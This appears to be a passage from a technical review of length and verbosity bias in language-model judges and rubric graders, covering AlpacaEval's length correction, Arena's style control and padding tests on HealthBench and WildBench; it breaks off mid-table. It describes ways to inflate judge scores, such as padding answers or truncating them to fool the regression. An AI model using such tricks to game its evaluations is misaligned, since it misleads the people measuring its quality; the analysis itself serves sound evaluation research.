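Xu and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each judge, which is positive if the judge prefers elaboration and zero if it is indifferent. The values are only meaningful relative to one another. Cheap judges had the largest coefficients, with +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 judged only one set of 30 answers and GPT-5.1 only three sets, so the study could have missed a small bias in either.

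Claude's score in Soumik's test may not apply to other Claude models. In the newer results, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards terse answers (−0.50), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards elaborated ones (+0.46).

This kind of preference can make a ranking less accurate. Each set of 30 answers contained five that were entirely correct. Rankings based on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts placed only 56% of these in the top five on average, and collecting more verdicts did not help. Rankings based on GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.8 placed all of them in the top five.

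Xu and colleagues also prove that ordinary comparisons cannot separate a taste for length from a response to quality, however many there are. Let θ be an answer's quality, and let x be 1 if the answer is elaborated and 0 if it is terse. Leaving out a term for the order of the answers, their model is

P(judge prefers a to b) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Suppose an elaborated answer beats a terse one about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a value of 1 inside the brackets. The elaborated answer might be better by 1 with c = 0, or the two might be equally good with c = 1. Both accounts predict the same verdicts, and the same trade works for every pair in the collection at once. When the researchers increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, the evidence about c remained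 exactly zero.

Comparing two versions of the same content at different lengths removes the ambiguity. Both versions have the same θ, which cancels, so the judge's choice depends only on c and the order in which the versions appear. Expansion pairs work for this reason, provided the rewriting leaves the content unchanged. A correction fitted to ordinary comparisons, such as the regression used on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, needs an assumption about how length and quality are related.

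### A near-zero correlation

By contrast, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found very little verbosity bias. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 2,391 human-labelled comparisons from MT-Bench. They measured bias as the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict. The largest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini. They recommend that developers stop emphasizing verbosity bias in standard pairwise tests, though they caution that they used only one prompt and one measure of bias.

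These values are surprisingly low. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reports that answer length correlates strongly with win rate in MT-Bench data, for both human annotators and GPT-4. Norman and colleagues' judges agreed with humans on 79–85% of the pairs that humans had not called a tie, so they should have shown some of the same correlation.

The values are even closer to zero than chance would normally produce. If each judge saw every pair in both orders, it gave about 4,800 verdicts, and the correlation between two unrelated quantities would have a standard error of at least 0.014. Yet all 21 values are below 0.011. The calculation may have reversed the verdict but not the length difference when the answers swapped places, so that the two orders cancelled out, but this is only a guess. Even a correctly calculated correlation would mix the effect of length with the effect of quality, so the result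 is weak evidence that verbosity bias has gone. GPT-4o-mini consistently preferred elaboration in Xu and colleagues' controlled pairs, which is better evidence that some judges still have the bias.

### Human raters favour length too

Developers often validate a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, but people may also favour longer answers. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected human and GPT-4 verdicts on 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Both tended to prefer the longer answer, humans slightly more so. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time.

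This doesn't prove that either was biased, since the longer answers may have been better. But if human raters do favour longer answers, a judge that shares their bias will agree with them more often. Suppose the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs and the shorter answer is better in the other 50. Human raters choose correctly in all but 10 pairs, where they wrongly choose the longer answer. A judge that copies their choices reaches 100% agreement, while one that always picks the better answer reaches only 90%. On Saito and colleagues' measure, the copying judge scores 0, while the accurate judge scores −0.17 and appears to be biased towards short answers.

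Whether verbosity bias matters depends on what the judge is for. Saito and colleagues wanted to replace human labels with cheaper ones, and argue that a judge only has to reach the same verdicts as people, whether or not the longer answers are more helpful. That standard is reasonable for predicting human preferences, but it doesn't justify the bias in a judge meant to measure correctness or a rubric grader meant to apply written criteria.

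Human verdicts are more informative when people see the same controlled pairs as the judge. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The three language-model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, departed most from the human majority on length and vagueness, and a preference for length shared with people can't explain those differences.

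However, some of the rewrites added information as well as words. One example turns a short sentence about the benefits of exercise into a long one that also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic activity a day, a detail some readers would want. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the judges disagreed with people than of who was right.

Verbosity bias can be measured without relying on a rater's taste when each pair has a clear correct answer. LLMBar contains 419 pairs with human-annotated correct choices, and in some of its subsets the worse answer is deliberately made attractive. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge all of them. Testing it only on the ordinary pairs would have shown almost nothing wrong. It preferred the longer answer in 55% of those pairs, close to the 56% in which the longer answer was correct, and it agreed with the correct choice in 94%. In one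 of the adversarial subsets, it preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, although that answer was correct in only 13%, and agreement fell to 58%.

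## Length-controlled AlpacaEval: removing length by regression

Experimenters can measure verbosity bias with pairs of answers they build themselves, but a leaderboard has to use whatever answers the models give. Its maintainers can instead estimate how much length contributed to the judge's verdicts and remove that part. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this with a regression for one popular leaderboard in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, and others have since used similar corrections.

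### What AlpacaEval measured

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot from Stanford. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities, as a percentage, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

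AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. That was reasonable while AlpacaEval was a tool for developing Alpaca. Once it became a public leaderboard, model developers had a reason to exploit the judge's preferences, and they could do so far more than they could have exploited human preferences.

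Dubois and colleagues changed the scores by adding one sentence to the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, scored 50% without the added sentence, 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, scored 24.4% when asked for detail, which was higher than GPT-4 Turbo's score when asked to be concise.

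### The regression, step by step

The correction uses a logistic regression to predict the probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer to instruction x. Because the baseline never changes, the formula simplifies to

P = σ(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γₓ)

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The model term, θ, is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline.

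The length term is φ tanh(d/s), where d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Dividing by s puts the difference on a common scale. Because tanh is nearly linear around zero and levels off at 1, each extra paragraph adds less than the one before, and length can add at most φ.

In the instruction term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly the evaluated model's results follow that difficulty. The baseline might be unusually good at coding, for example, and accounting for such differences makes the other estimates more precise.

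Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first fit all the models together, with ψ fixed at 1, to estimate γₓ for each instruction. They then keep those γₓ values and fit each model separately, choosing the θ, φ and ψ that best predict the judge's verdicts on that model's 805 answers. Adding a new model to the leaderboard therefore leaves the existing scores unchanged.

The last step is to set the length term to zero, as if every answer had been exactly as long as the baseline's, and average the predictions:

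corrected win rate = 100 × average of σ(θ + ψ × γₓ) over all instructions

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot has θ = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and ψ = 1, and the standard deviation of its length differences is 800 characters. Three of its answers might look like this:

| Instruction | γₓ | Extra characters | Length term | Win probability | Win probability with the length term at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
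| A | −1 | 400 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| C | 1 | 800 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Average | | | | 0.54 | 0.41 |

For instruction B, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1,200 / 800) = 0.72. The sum inside the brackets is −0.4 + 0.72 = 0.32, and σ(0.32) is 0.58. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the probability is 0.40. On these three instructions, the chatbot appears to beat the baseline with a win rate of 54%, but removing the length term lowers its win rate to 41%.

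A developer could also try to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The simple regression attributed the losses to short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes a poor record to the model term before length. This reduced the inflated win rate to 12.2% and made almost no difference to models that were not cheating.

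### What changed on the leaderboard

The correction made win rates much less sensitive to the added sentence:

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, corrected | Standard, raw | Standard, corrected | Detailed, raw | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
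| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

The normalised standard deviation across the three prompts, which measures spread relative to the win rates, fell from 25% to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41.4 to 9.7 percentage points, but the older GPT-4's shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model asked for detail may give more useful facts.

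Dubois and colleagues also compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07), but Arena voters may also favour longer answers, so closer agreement with them is imperfect evidence that the length bias is gone.

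Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters compared with the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained on preference data. One of these, from Snorkel, averaged 2,616 characters per answer and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this if developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

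Length-Controlled AlpacaEval also reports results for two simpler corrections. The first averages the win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones. It reduced the spread to 15%, but the truncation trick gained 40.8 points under it, compared with 8.5 under the regression. The second divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It did nearly as well as the regression and resisted truncation better, but its result is not a true win rate.

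### The causal question, and models that are always long

Dubois and colleagues frame their aim as a causal question, asking what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. In their account, the choice of model affects the verdict directly, through the quality of the answer, and indirectly, through its length. Setting the length term to zero should leave only the direct effect.

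Xu and colleagues proved that ordinary comparisons cannot separate quality from a preference for length if each answer may have its own quality. The AlpacaEval regression avoids this problem by assuming that each model has a single θ, adjusted only for the instruction. But if a model writes longer answers when it has more to say, the regression will attribute some of those answers' quality to φ, and the correction will remove it.

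D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, that AlpacaEval does not check whether each model gives both long and short answers. Estimating the effect of length requires both, a condition that statisticians call positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there is no data on how it performs at the baseline's length.

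Suppose a model's answers are always 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations longer than the baseline's, and it wins 60% of the time. Over that range tanh stays between 0.91 and 0.99, so the length term is almost constant and the regression can hardly distinguish it from θ. A fit with θ = 0.4 and φ = 0 gives a corrected win rate of 60%, and a fit with θ = −0.4 and φ = 0.84 gives 40%, though both predict nearly the same verdicts. The penalty on φ favours the first fit, so the corrected win rate of a model that is always long may still include the advantage it gets from length.

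D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected an error of this kind in one of their results. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to imitate answers from a stronger one. Its answers became 1,883 characters longer on average, and its corrected win rate rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, its best gain was only 2.5 points in one edition and 5.1 in another.

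That mismatch is weak evidence, because another of their models gained 7.6 points on AlpacaEval and at most 4.3 on MixEval-Hard, though its answers grew by only 386 characters. A third model's result is more suspicious, because its answers grew by about 10,000 characters and its corrected win rate rose by 1.9 points, while its best result on the first edition of MixEval-Hard was 6.5 points below the original model's. However, it gained 1.7 points on the second edition.

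D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its usual answers don't vary enough in length. Dubois and colleagues had already collected such answers with their concise and detailed prompts, but they calculated a separate corrected win rate for each version instead of combining the versions to estimate the effect of length.

### Length as information

Removing the effect of length can also remove credit for information, because longer answers often contain more of it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality of an answer into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They hypothesize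 that a judge responds to the sum of the two.

The test compared GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with ones it wrote under different instructions. Repeating an answer three times added length but no information, and the repeated answers had a win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost to the ordinary ones. But the judge preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary ones to concise ones. It therefore appears to reward information more than length, which would explain why crude padding can fail where elaboration succeeds.

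Hu and colleagues' measure of information is questionable, though, because they use conditional entropy, which measures statistical variety and doesn't show whether the content is true or useful. Information also can't explain every preference for length, since in Xu and colleagues' experiment GPT-4o-mini favoured elaboration that added no content.

Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead of correcting for them. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of reference answers by GPT-4 Turbo: up to 200 words, 200–400 words, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each answer with a reference from the same band. They also asked 25 people who work in technology to judge the same pairs. These are the win rates, in per cent, for GPT-4 Turbo under three prompts:

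| Prompt | People, usual reference | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected by regression | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

In all three rows, the corrected win rate is closer than the raw one to people's votes on answers of similar length. Those votes are a fairer standard than votes on the usual reference answers, because the regression is supposed to estimate the result at equal length. Hu and colleagues conclude that the regression is unreliable because the raw win rates are much closer to people's votes on the usual reference answers.

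The regression was less accurate for other models. When Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B gave concise answers, people preferred them to references of similar length only 7.2% and 8.6% of the time, but the corrected win rates were 25.7% and 31.0%. Positivity is likely to fail for concise answers, because nearly all of them are shorter than the baseline's.

The AdapAlpaca reference answers also test the correction, because one model wrote them at five lengths. Their raw win rate against the usual reference rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then dipped to 67.0% at 913 words. The corrected rate rose only from 43.8% to 54.3%, then fell to 36.2%. The longest answers may have been worse, as Hu and colleagues suggest, but the corrected rate fell by 18 points while the raw rate fell by 4. This suggests that the correction is also unreliable for such long answers, and here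 it may have lowered their win rate too much.

Matching answers by length avoids the regression's assumptions and can show how much of a gain remains when lengths are similar. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, tends to make the model's answers longer. For three sizes of an open model called Tülu 2, DPO added 4.7 to 8.3 points to the win rate on AlpacaEval and 3.2 to 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, where the judge compares answers of similar length. Most of the gain therefore remained after matching.

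But matching, like regression, does not treat choosing a suitable length as part of answering well. If a model writes 900 words where 50 would do, AdapAlpaca compares its answer with another of 800 to 1,000 words and does not penalize the extra length. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their correction assumes people want to compare models at equal length.

### Style control and later leaderboards

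Four months after Dubois and colleagues published their correction, the organisers of Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes "style control", which adjusts for length and the use of headers, bold text and lists. Arena already ranked models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which gives each model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds the style differences between the two responses to the regression, so the strengths no longer include the effect of those differences.

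Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the formatting coefficients ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a one-unit advantage in length would raise an even chance of winning to about 56%. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

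Unlike AlpacaEval, style control divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so 20 extra tokens (the word fragments that models process) matter much more to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. It also estimates a single length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates one for each. Data from other models can then help correct the score of a model whose answers are always long, which eases the positivity problem. This works only if length affects votes in the same way for every model.

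LMSYS cautions that the analysis is observational. For example, explaining the steps in an answer to a reasoning question makes the answer both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate the two effects.

The approach has since spread. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. On that leaderboard, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its competitor and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Controlling for all three moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

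Arena's *FAQ* shows that Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still used style control in 2026. But according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its web search leaderboard in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena used the same regression method to remove two other biases from votes collected during ongoing chats. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

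The AlpacaEval leaderboard has become more outdated than the method. Its baseline is a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so a win rate against it is a poor measure of the differences between current models.

### Why the correction does not fit rubric scores

In a pairwise comparison, a length difference of zero is a natural neutral point. A rubric grader scores one answer at a time, so someone has to choose a standard length to compare it with, and the right choice depends on the question.

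Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, deal with this by writing the shortest sufficient answer to each of 304 simple prompts and counting the characters each response uses beyond that length. They argue that without such a reference, a measure of length could not separate necessary content from excess. A reference is easy to write for a question about a capital city, but much harder for a medical question with a dozen criteria, where different good answers may include different details.

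A more serious problem is that longer answers can meet more criteria. Suppose a flawless grader applies the bread rubric from the first section to four answers, which state one, two, three and four of its points, and each point takes 15 words. The answers score 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00. In a regression of score on length, every 15 words would add 0.25, so adjusting all four scores to a length of 30 words would make each of them 0.50. The correction would erase the differences the rubric was supposed to measure, even though the grader had no length bias.

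Even when a grader gives false credit for padding, the effect depends on which criteria the answer already meets. Poor answers gain the most, so a single length coefficient would correct them too little or good answers too much. Applying the regression to individual verdicts would help, but a longer answer may still meet a criterion because it contains the required fact.

AlpacaEval's correction also adjusts a model's average over 805 instructions, whereas training needs a score for each answer. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses rubrics, instead adjusts scores for length with a per-character deduction.

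## Off-topic sentences added to HealthBench and WildBench answers

HealthBench's original scoring rule has no deduction for length, so padding can lower a score only if one of the criteria penalises it. *RubricRobustness* added off-topic sentences to answers that the grader had already scored, on HealthBench and on a general-purpose benchmark called WildBench, and found that scores fell slowly. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu see this as a blind spot, but much of it follows from the form of the rubrics, and how far scores should have fallen is debatable.

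### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, and the model under test writes the final reply in each. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source version of the benchmark. The physicians wrote a separate rubric for every conversation. National Law Review's *HealthBench* gives the total as 48,562 distinct criteria, about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for faults.

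*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the grader's instructions. The grader, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and a single criterion, writes a short explanation and returns true or false. For a negative criterion, "true" means the answer has the fault. One example in the instructions is the criterion "Is overly verbose", which a concise answer does not meet.

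Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the scoring rule:

score = (points for positive criteria met − points for faults present) / total positive points

Unlike in the first section's formula, an answer without faults avoids a deduction but earns nothing extra. The earlier prediction of the expected change still holds if we replace the total weight with the total positive points.

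Inspect Evals illustrates the rule with a woman who has diabetes and is afraid of starting insulin:

| Criterion | Points | Could off-topic sentences change a correct verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | No |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | No |
| Addresses her fear of needles | +6 | No |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | +4 | No |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | Only if they make clinical claims |
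| Is too complex and technical | −2 | Unlikely |

An answer that meets the four positive criteria and has neither fault scores 22/22, or 1. Adding ten sentences about lighthouses would not change the score if the grader made no errors. A grader that mistook them for technical complexity would deduct only 2 points, giving a score of 0.91.

A bad answer can score below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a reply about a haemophilia patient whose bleeding would not stop. The reply earned 7 of 25 possible points for mentioning fluids but lost 10 for not directing the user to emergency help, so its raw score was −0.12. Their pseudocode raises negative scores to zero. Flathers and colleagues, following OpenAI's code, do this only to the average over all conversations. A padding test should keep negative scores for individual answers, because an answer already at zero cannot fall further.

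The same grader also needs to score both the original and padded answers. When Flathers and colleagues gave identical answers to three graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them 0.12 higher on average than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### WildBench's checklists

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,024 difficult requests selected from more than a million real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each request, and people reviewed the checklists. The judge reads the whole checklist, lists the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and gives one score from 1 to 10. This score isn't calculated from separate verdicts on each question, so the judge can mark an answer down for filler even if the checklist doesn't mention it. But the examples of faults in the scoring instructions include factual errors and missing information, not irrelevant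 material.

One request is for an essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit. Its checklist includes questions about length, style, content and clear structure. Adding off-topic sentences to a 1,150-word essay would count against its structure but could make it long enough. Even a flawless grader would then have to mark the length requirement as met, so a minimum length is an exception to the rule that padding cannot earn credit.

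Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench resists length bias. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, for example, write answers of almost the same average length but rank 33rd and 5th out of 40. This shows that other factors affect the ranking, but length could still affect it too. WildBench's individual score has no length penalty, unlike its separate pairwise metric, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

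### Filler compared with reversed statements

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu reversed the meaning of sentences in answers, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones. They measured how the score fell as the share of altered sentences rose. The slopes for reversed statements were about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. With irrelevant additions, they often had to perturb more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. For a 20-sentence answer, 35% means 7 extra sentences, or 11 if the share refers to the lengthened answer.

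The graders reacted when reversed statements changed the content of an answer, so general unresponsiveness does not explain the result. The HealthBench judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, by contrast, usually ignored a reversed criterion.

The two sets of figures are hard to compare because one gives a slope and the other a threshold. If the slope of −0.38 refers to points on HealthBench's scale, an answer that starts at 0.60 loses a quarter of its score when 39% of its sentences are reversed, and one that starts at 0.40 does so at 26%. A filler threshold of just over 35% would be close to these figures, but one of 80% would be far from them. Two slopes measured on the same answers would be easier to compare.

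The damage from altering a given share of sentences also depends on the type of alteration. Reversing a third of an answer's statements removes much of its correct content and adds errors, so the answer can lose credit on criteria that require particular content and be penalized for misinformation. Adding off-topic sentences removes nothing and usually introduces no false medical claims. It fits neither of the two kinds of rewrite that Dev and colleagues test, because it leaves every original claim intact but makes the answer worse to read.

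### Few criteria can register filler

Filler is most likely to violate a communication criterion. According to Inspect Evals, these make up 8% of HealthBench's criteria, compared with 39% for completeness, 33% for accuracy, 16% for context awareness and 4% for instruction following. Each conversation has about ten criteria, so on average fewer than one concerns communication, and some of those cover other matters, such as using vocabulary the reader will understand. The share is similar in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, where 75 of 1,021 criteria concern communication. Rubrics may be stricter about excess in the 7.2% of HealthBench conversations that test whether an answer has the right amount of detail.

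Negative criteria are of limited help against filler because some of them penalise omissions, which adding filler does not create. The haemophilia rubric, for example, deducts 10 points for failing to direct the user to emergency help. In *JHealthBench-L*, models incurred most of their heaviest penalties, those of 8 to 10 points, on completeness criteria.

The position of the filler sometimes matters more than the amount. The haemophilia rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences. An answer that did this and also mentioned fluids would score 17/25, or 0.68. Adding two off-topic sentences at the end would leave the score unchanged, but adding them at the beginning would push the instruction into the third sentence and reduce the score to 7/25, or 0.28. That large drop would be correct, since the delay could matter in an emergency.

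A rubric can also measure relevance directly, but padding can still lower the total score only slightly. *SpineBench* (2025), a benchmark for spinal medicine, rates the relevance of a report from 1 to 5. A report with no irrelevant content gets 5, one with minor redundant information gets 4, and one that mixes relevant and irrelevant information gets 3. An otherwise perfect report in which a third of the sentences were filler would probably get 3. If relevance were one of ten equally weighted ratings, the total would fall from 50 to 48, or by 4%.

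If no criterion covers the filler, a 25% fall in the score would mean that the grader had missed facts still in the answer. A test that used only the total score would count this error as sensitivity to filler. Distinguishing the two requires the verdicts on individual criteria.

### Blind spot or fair mark

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu argue that graders' blind spots matter because graders increasingly determine which AI systems look best. A benchmark that scores an answer that is one-third filler nearly the same as one without it fails to reflect a difference that most readers would notice. In medicine, filler can also make a warning easy to miss or make a patient doubt the rest of the advice.

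However, a correct answer with filler is still mostly a good answer. In the insulin example, an answer without the safety monitoring instructions would lose 7 of 22 points, or 32%. A 25% deduction for filler would be almost as large as the one for failing to tell a patient how to watch for low blood sugar. Many patients would rather skip a few strange sentences than miss those instructions. The slow fall in scores is good evidence that the rubrics give little weight to relevance, but it doesn't show that this weight is wrong or that the graders applied the rubrics badly. It also doesn't show that adding off-topic filler helps, since the scores went down.

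Human graders could settle much of this dispute. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares the fall in an automatic score with the fall that people consider appropriate. In simplified form,

deviation = fall people consider appropriate − fall in the automatic score

A positive deviation means the automatic score is too lenient. In *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), 15 annotators rated how much each kind of change should affect the score, on a scale from 0 to 10. But people who know that someone has damaged a text may exaggerate the damage. For HealthBench, it would be better to show each physician either the original answer or the padded one, but not both.

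One group of physicians could apply the rubric, and another could rate the whole answer without it. If padding lowered the first group's scores much more than the grader's, the grader would be missing faults that the rubric covers. If the first group's scores held steady but the second group's ratings fell sharply, the rubric would be incomplete. If neither changed much, the grader's small drop in score would be correct. Overall ratings and rubric scores use different scales, so the experiment would also need answers with a known omission. For example, removing the insulin monitoring instructions would show how far the overall rating falls when an answer loses 7 rubric points.

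HealthBench includes physicians' verdicts, and GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. But the answers in that comparison had no added filler, so the result, like the agreement figures for essay scorers, does not show how well GPT-4.1 and physicians agree on padded answers.

A new comparison would have to be fairly large, because physicians often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had applied the same criterion to the same answer. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them, mostly when the answer was borderline. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so assigning the two versions to different physicians would add little noise from leniency. At that rate of disagreement, about 1,400 pairs of verdicts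 would measure the average change in the share of criteria met to within 2.5 percentage points. With ten criteria per answer, that is about 140 answers, or more if verdicts on the same answer tend to change together.

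## Short and long exam answers graded against a rubric

Most long answers are long because of how a model writes, not because someone has added off-topic sentences. Supporters of rubrics argue that this kind of length should not affect a score either, because a rubric lists only what matters. In a study of exam answers, one model wrote more than twice as much as another and earned almost the same marks. This seems to support their argument, but the models may also have differed in quality, and the study had no answers that differed only in length.

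### The claim that rubrics ignore length by design

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, describe rubric rewards as "insensitive to irrelevant aspects of the responses by design". They were looking for an alternative to reward models trained on pairs of answers. When they added answers from a stronger model to the reward model's training data, the chatbot trained with it won more comparisons (30.7%, up from 26.8%) but still scored about 0.30 on HealthBench. They suspect the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's style. A rubric should avoid this by stating the useful difference between two answers as a requirement, such as recommending an urgent scan, and leaving out the other differences.

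The argument holds for the scoring formula, which does not include length. But the verdicts come from a language model that reads the whole answer, so length could still influence them. Zhang and colleagues do not mention length in their claim or test for its effect.

*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, says that rubrics help reduce false positives from overly long outputs, where a judge wrongly prefers the longer answer. Its evidence is a single example. The prompt asks for a description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs, and one of the two answers breaks the limit. Two judges without a rubric preferred that answer, while the judge with a rubric preferred the shorter one. However, the rubric listed the paragraph limit as a hard rule and also asked for answers without unnecessary elaboration. The example shows that a rubric can penalise length when its criteria cover length,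 but it leaves open the harder question of whether length affects verdicts on unrelated criteria.

### Six writers and six graders

For *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Jhen-Ke Lin collected grades for answers of very different lengths. The 24 questions come from three Taiwanese national exams, cover eight subjects and are worth between 1 and 25 points each. Lin uses "rubric" more broadly than usual, to mean the official answer, if the exam board had published one, together with any criteria and their levels of credit. A strong model extracted the rubric for each question from the official documents.

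GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The same six configurations then served as graders. Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank sheet, and each grader marked all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades. The blank sheet always scored zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

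Lin concludes that the graders rewarded the criteria an answer covered, not its length. Within a typical question, longer answers did score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score. But Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520, and their mean scores were nearly equal, at 0.868 and 0.875. At high effort, Luna's 234-character answers beat Sonnet's 538-character ones by 0.055. Luna's mean score also rose from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, with almost no change in length.

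### How the correlation can disappear in the averages

Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, better known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when someone combines them. A made-up exam with two writers and three questions shows how it could happen:

| Question | Concise writer: characters | Concise writer: score | Wordy writer: characters | Wordy writer: score |
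|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.50 | 90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 110 | 1.00 | 80 | 0.50 |
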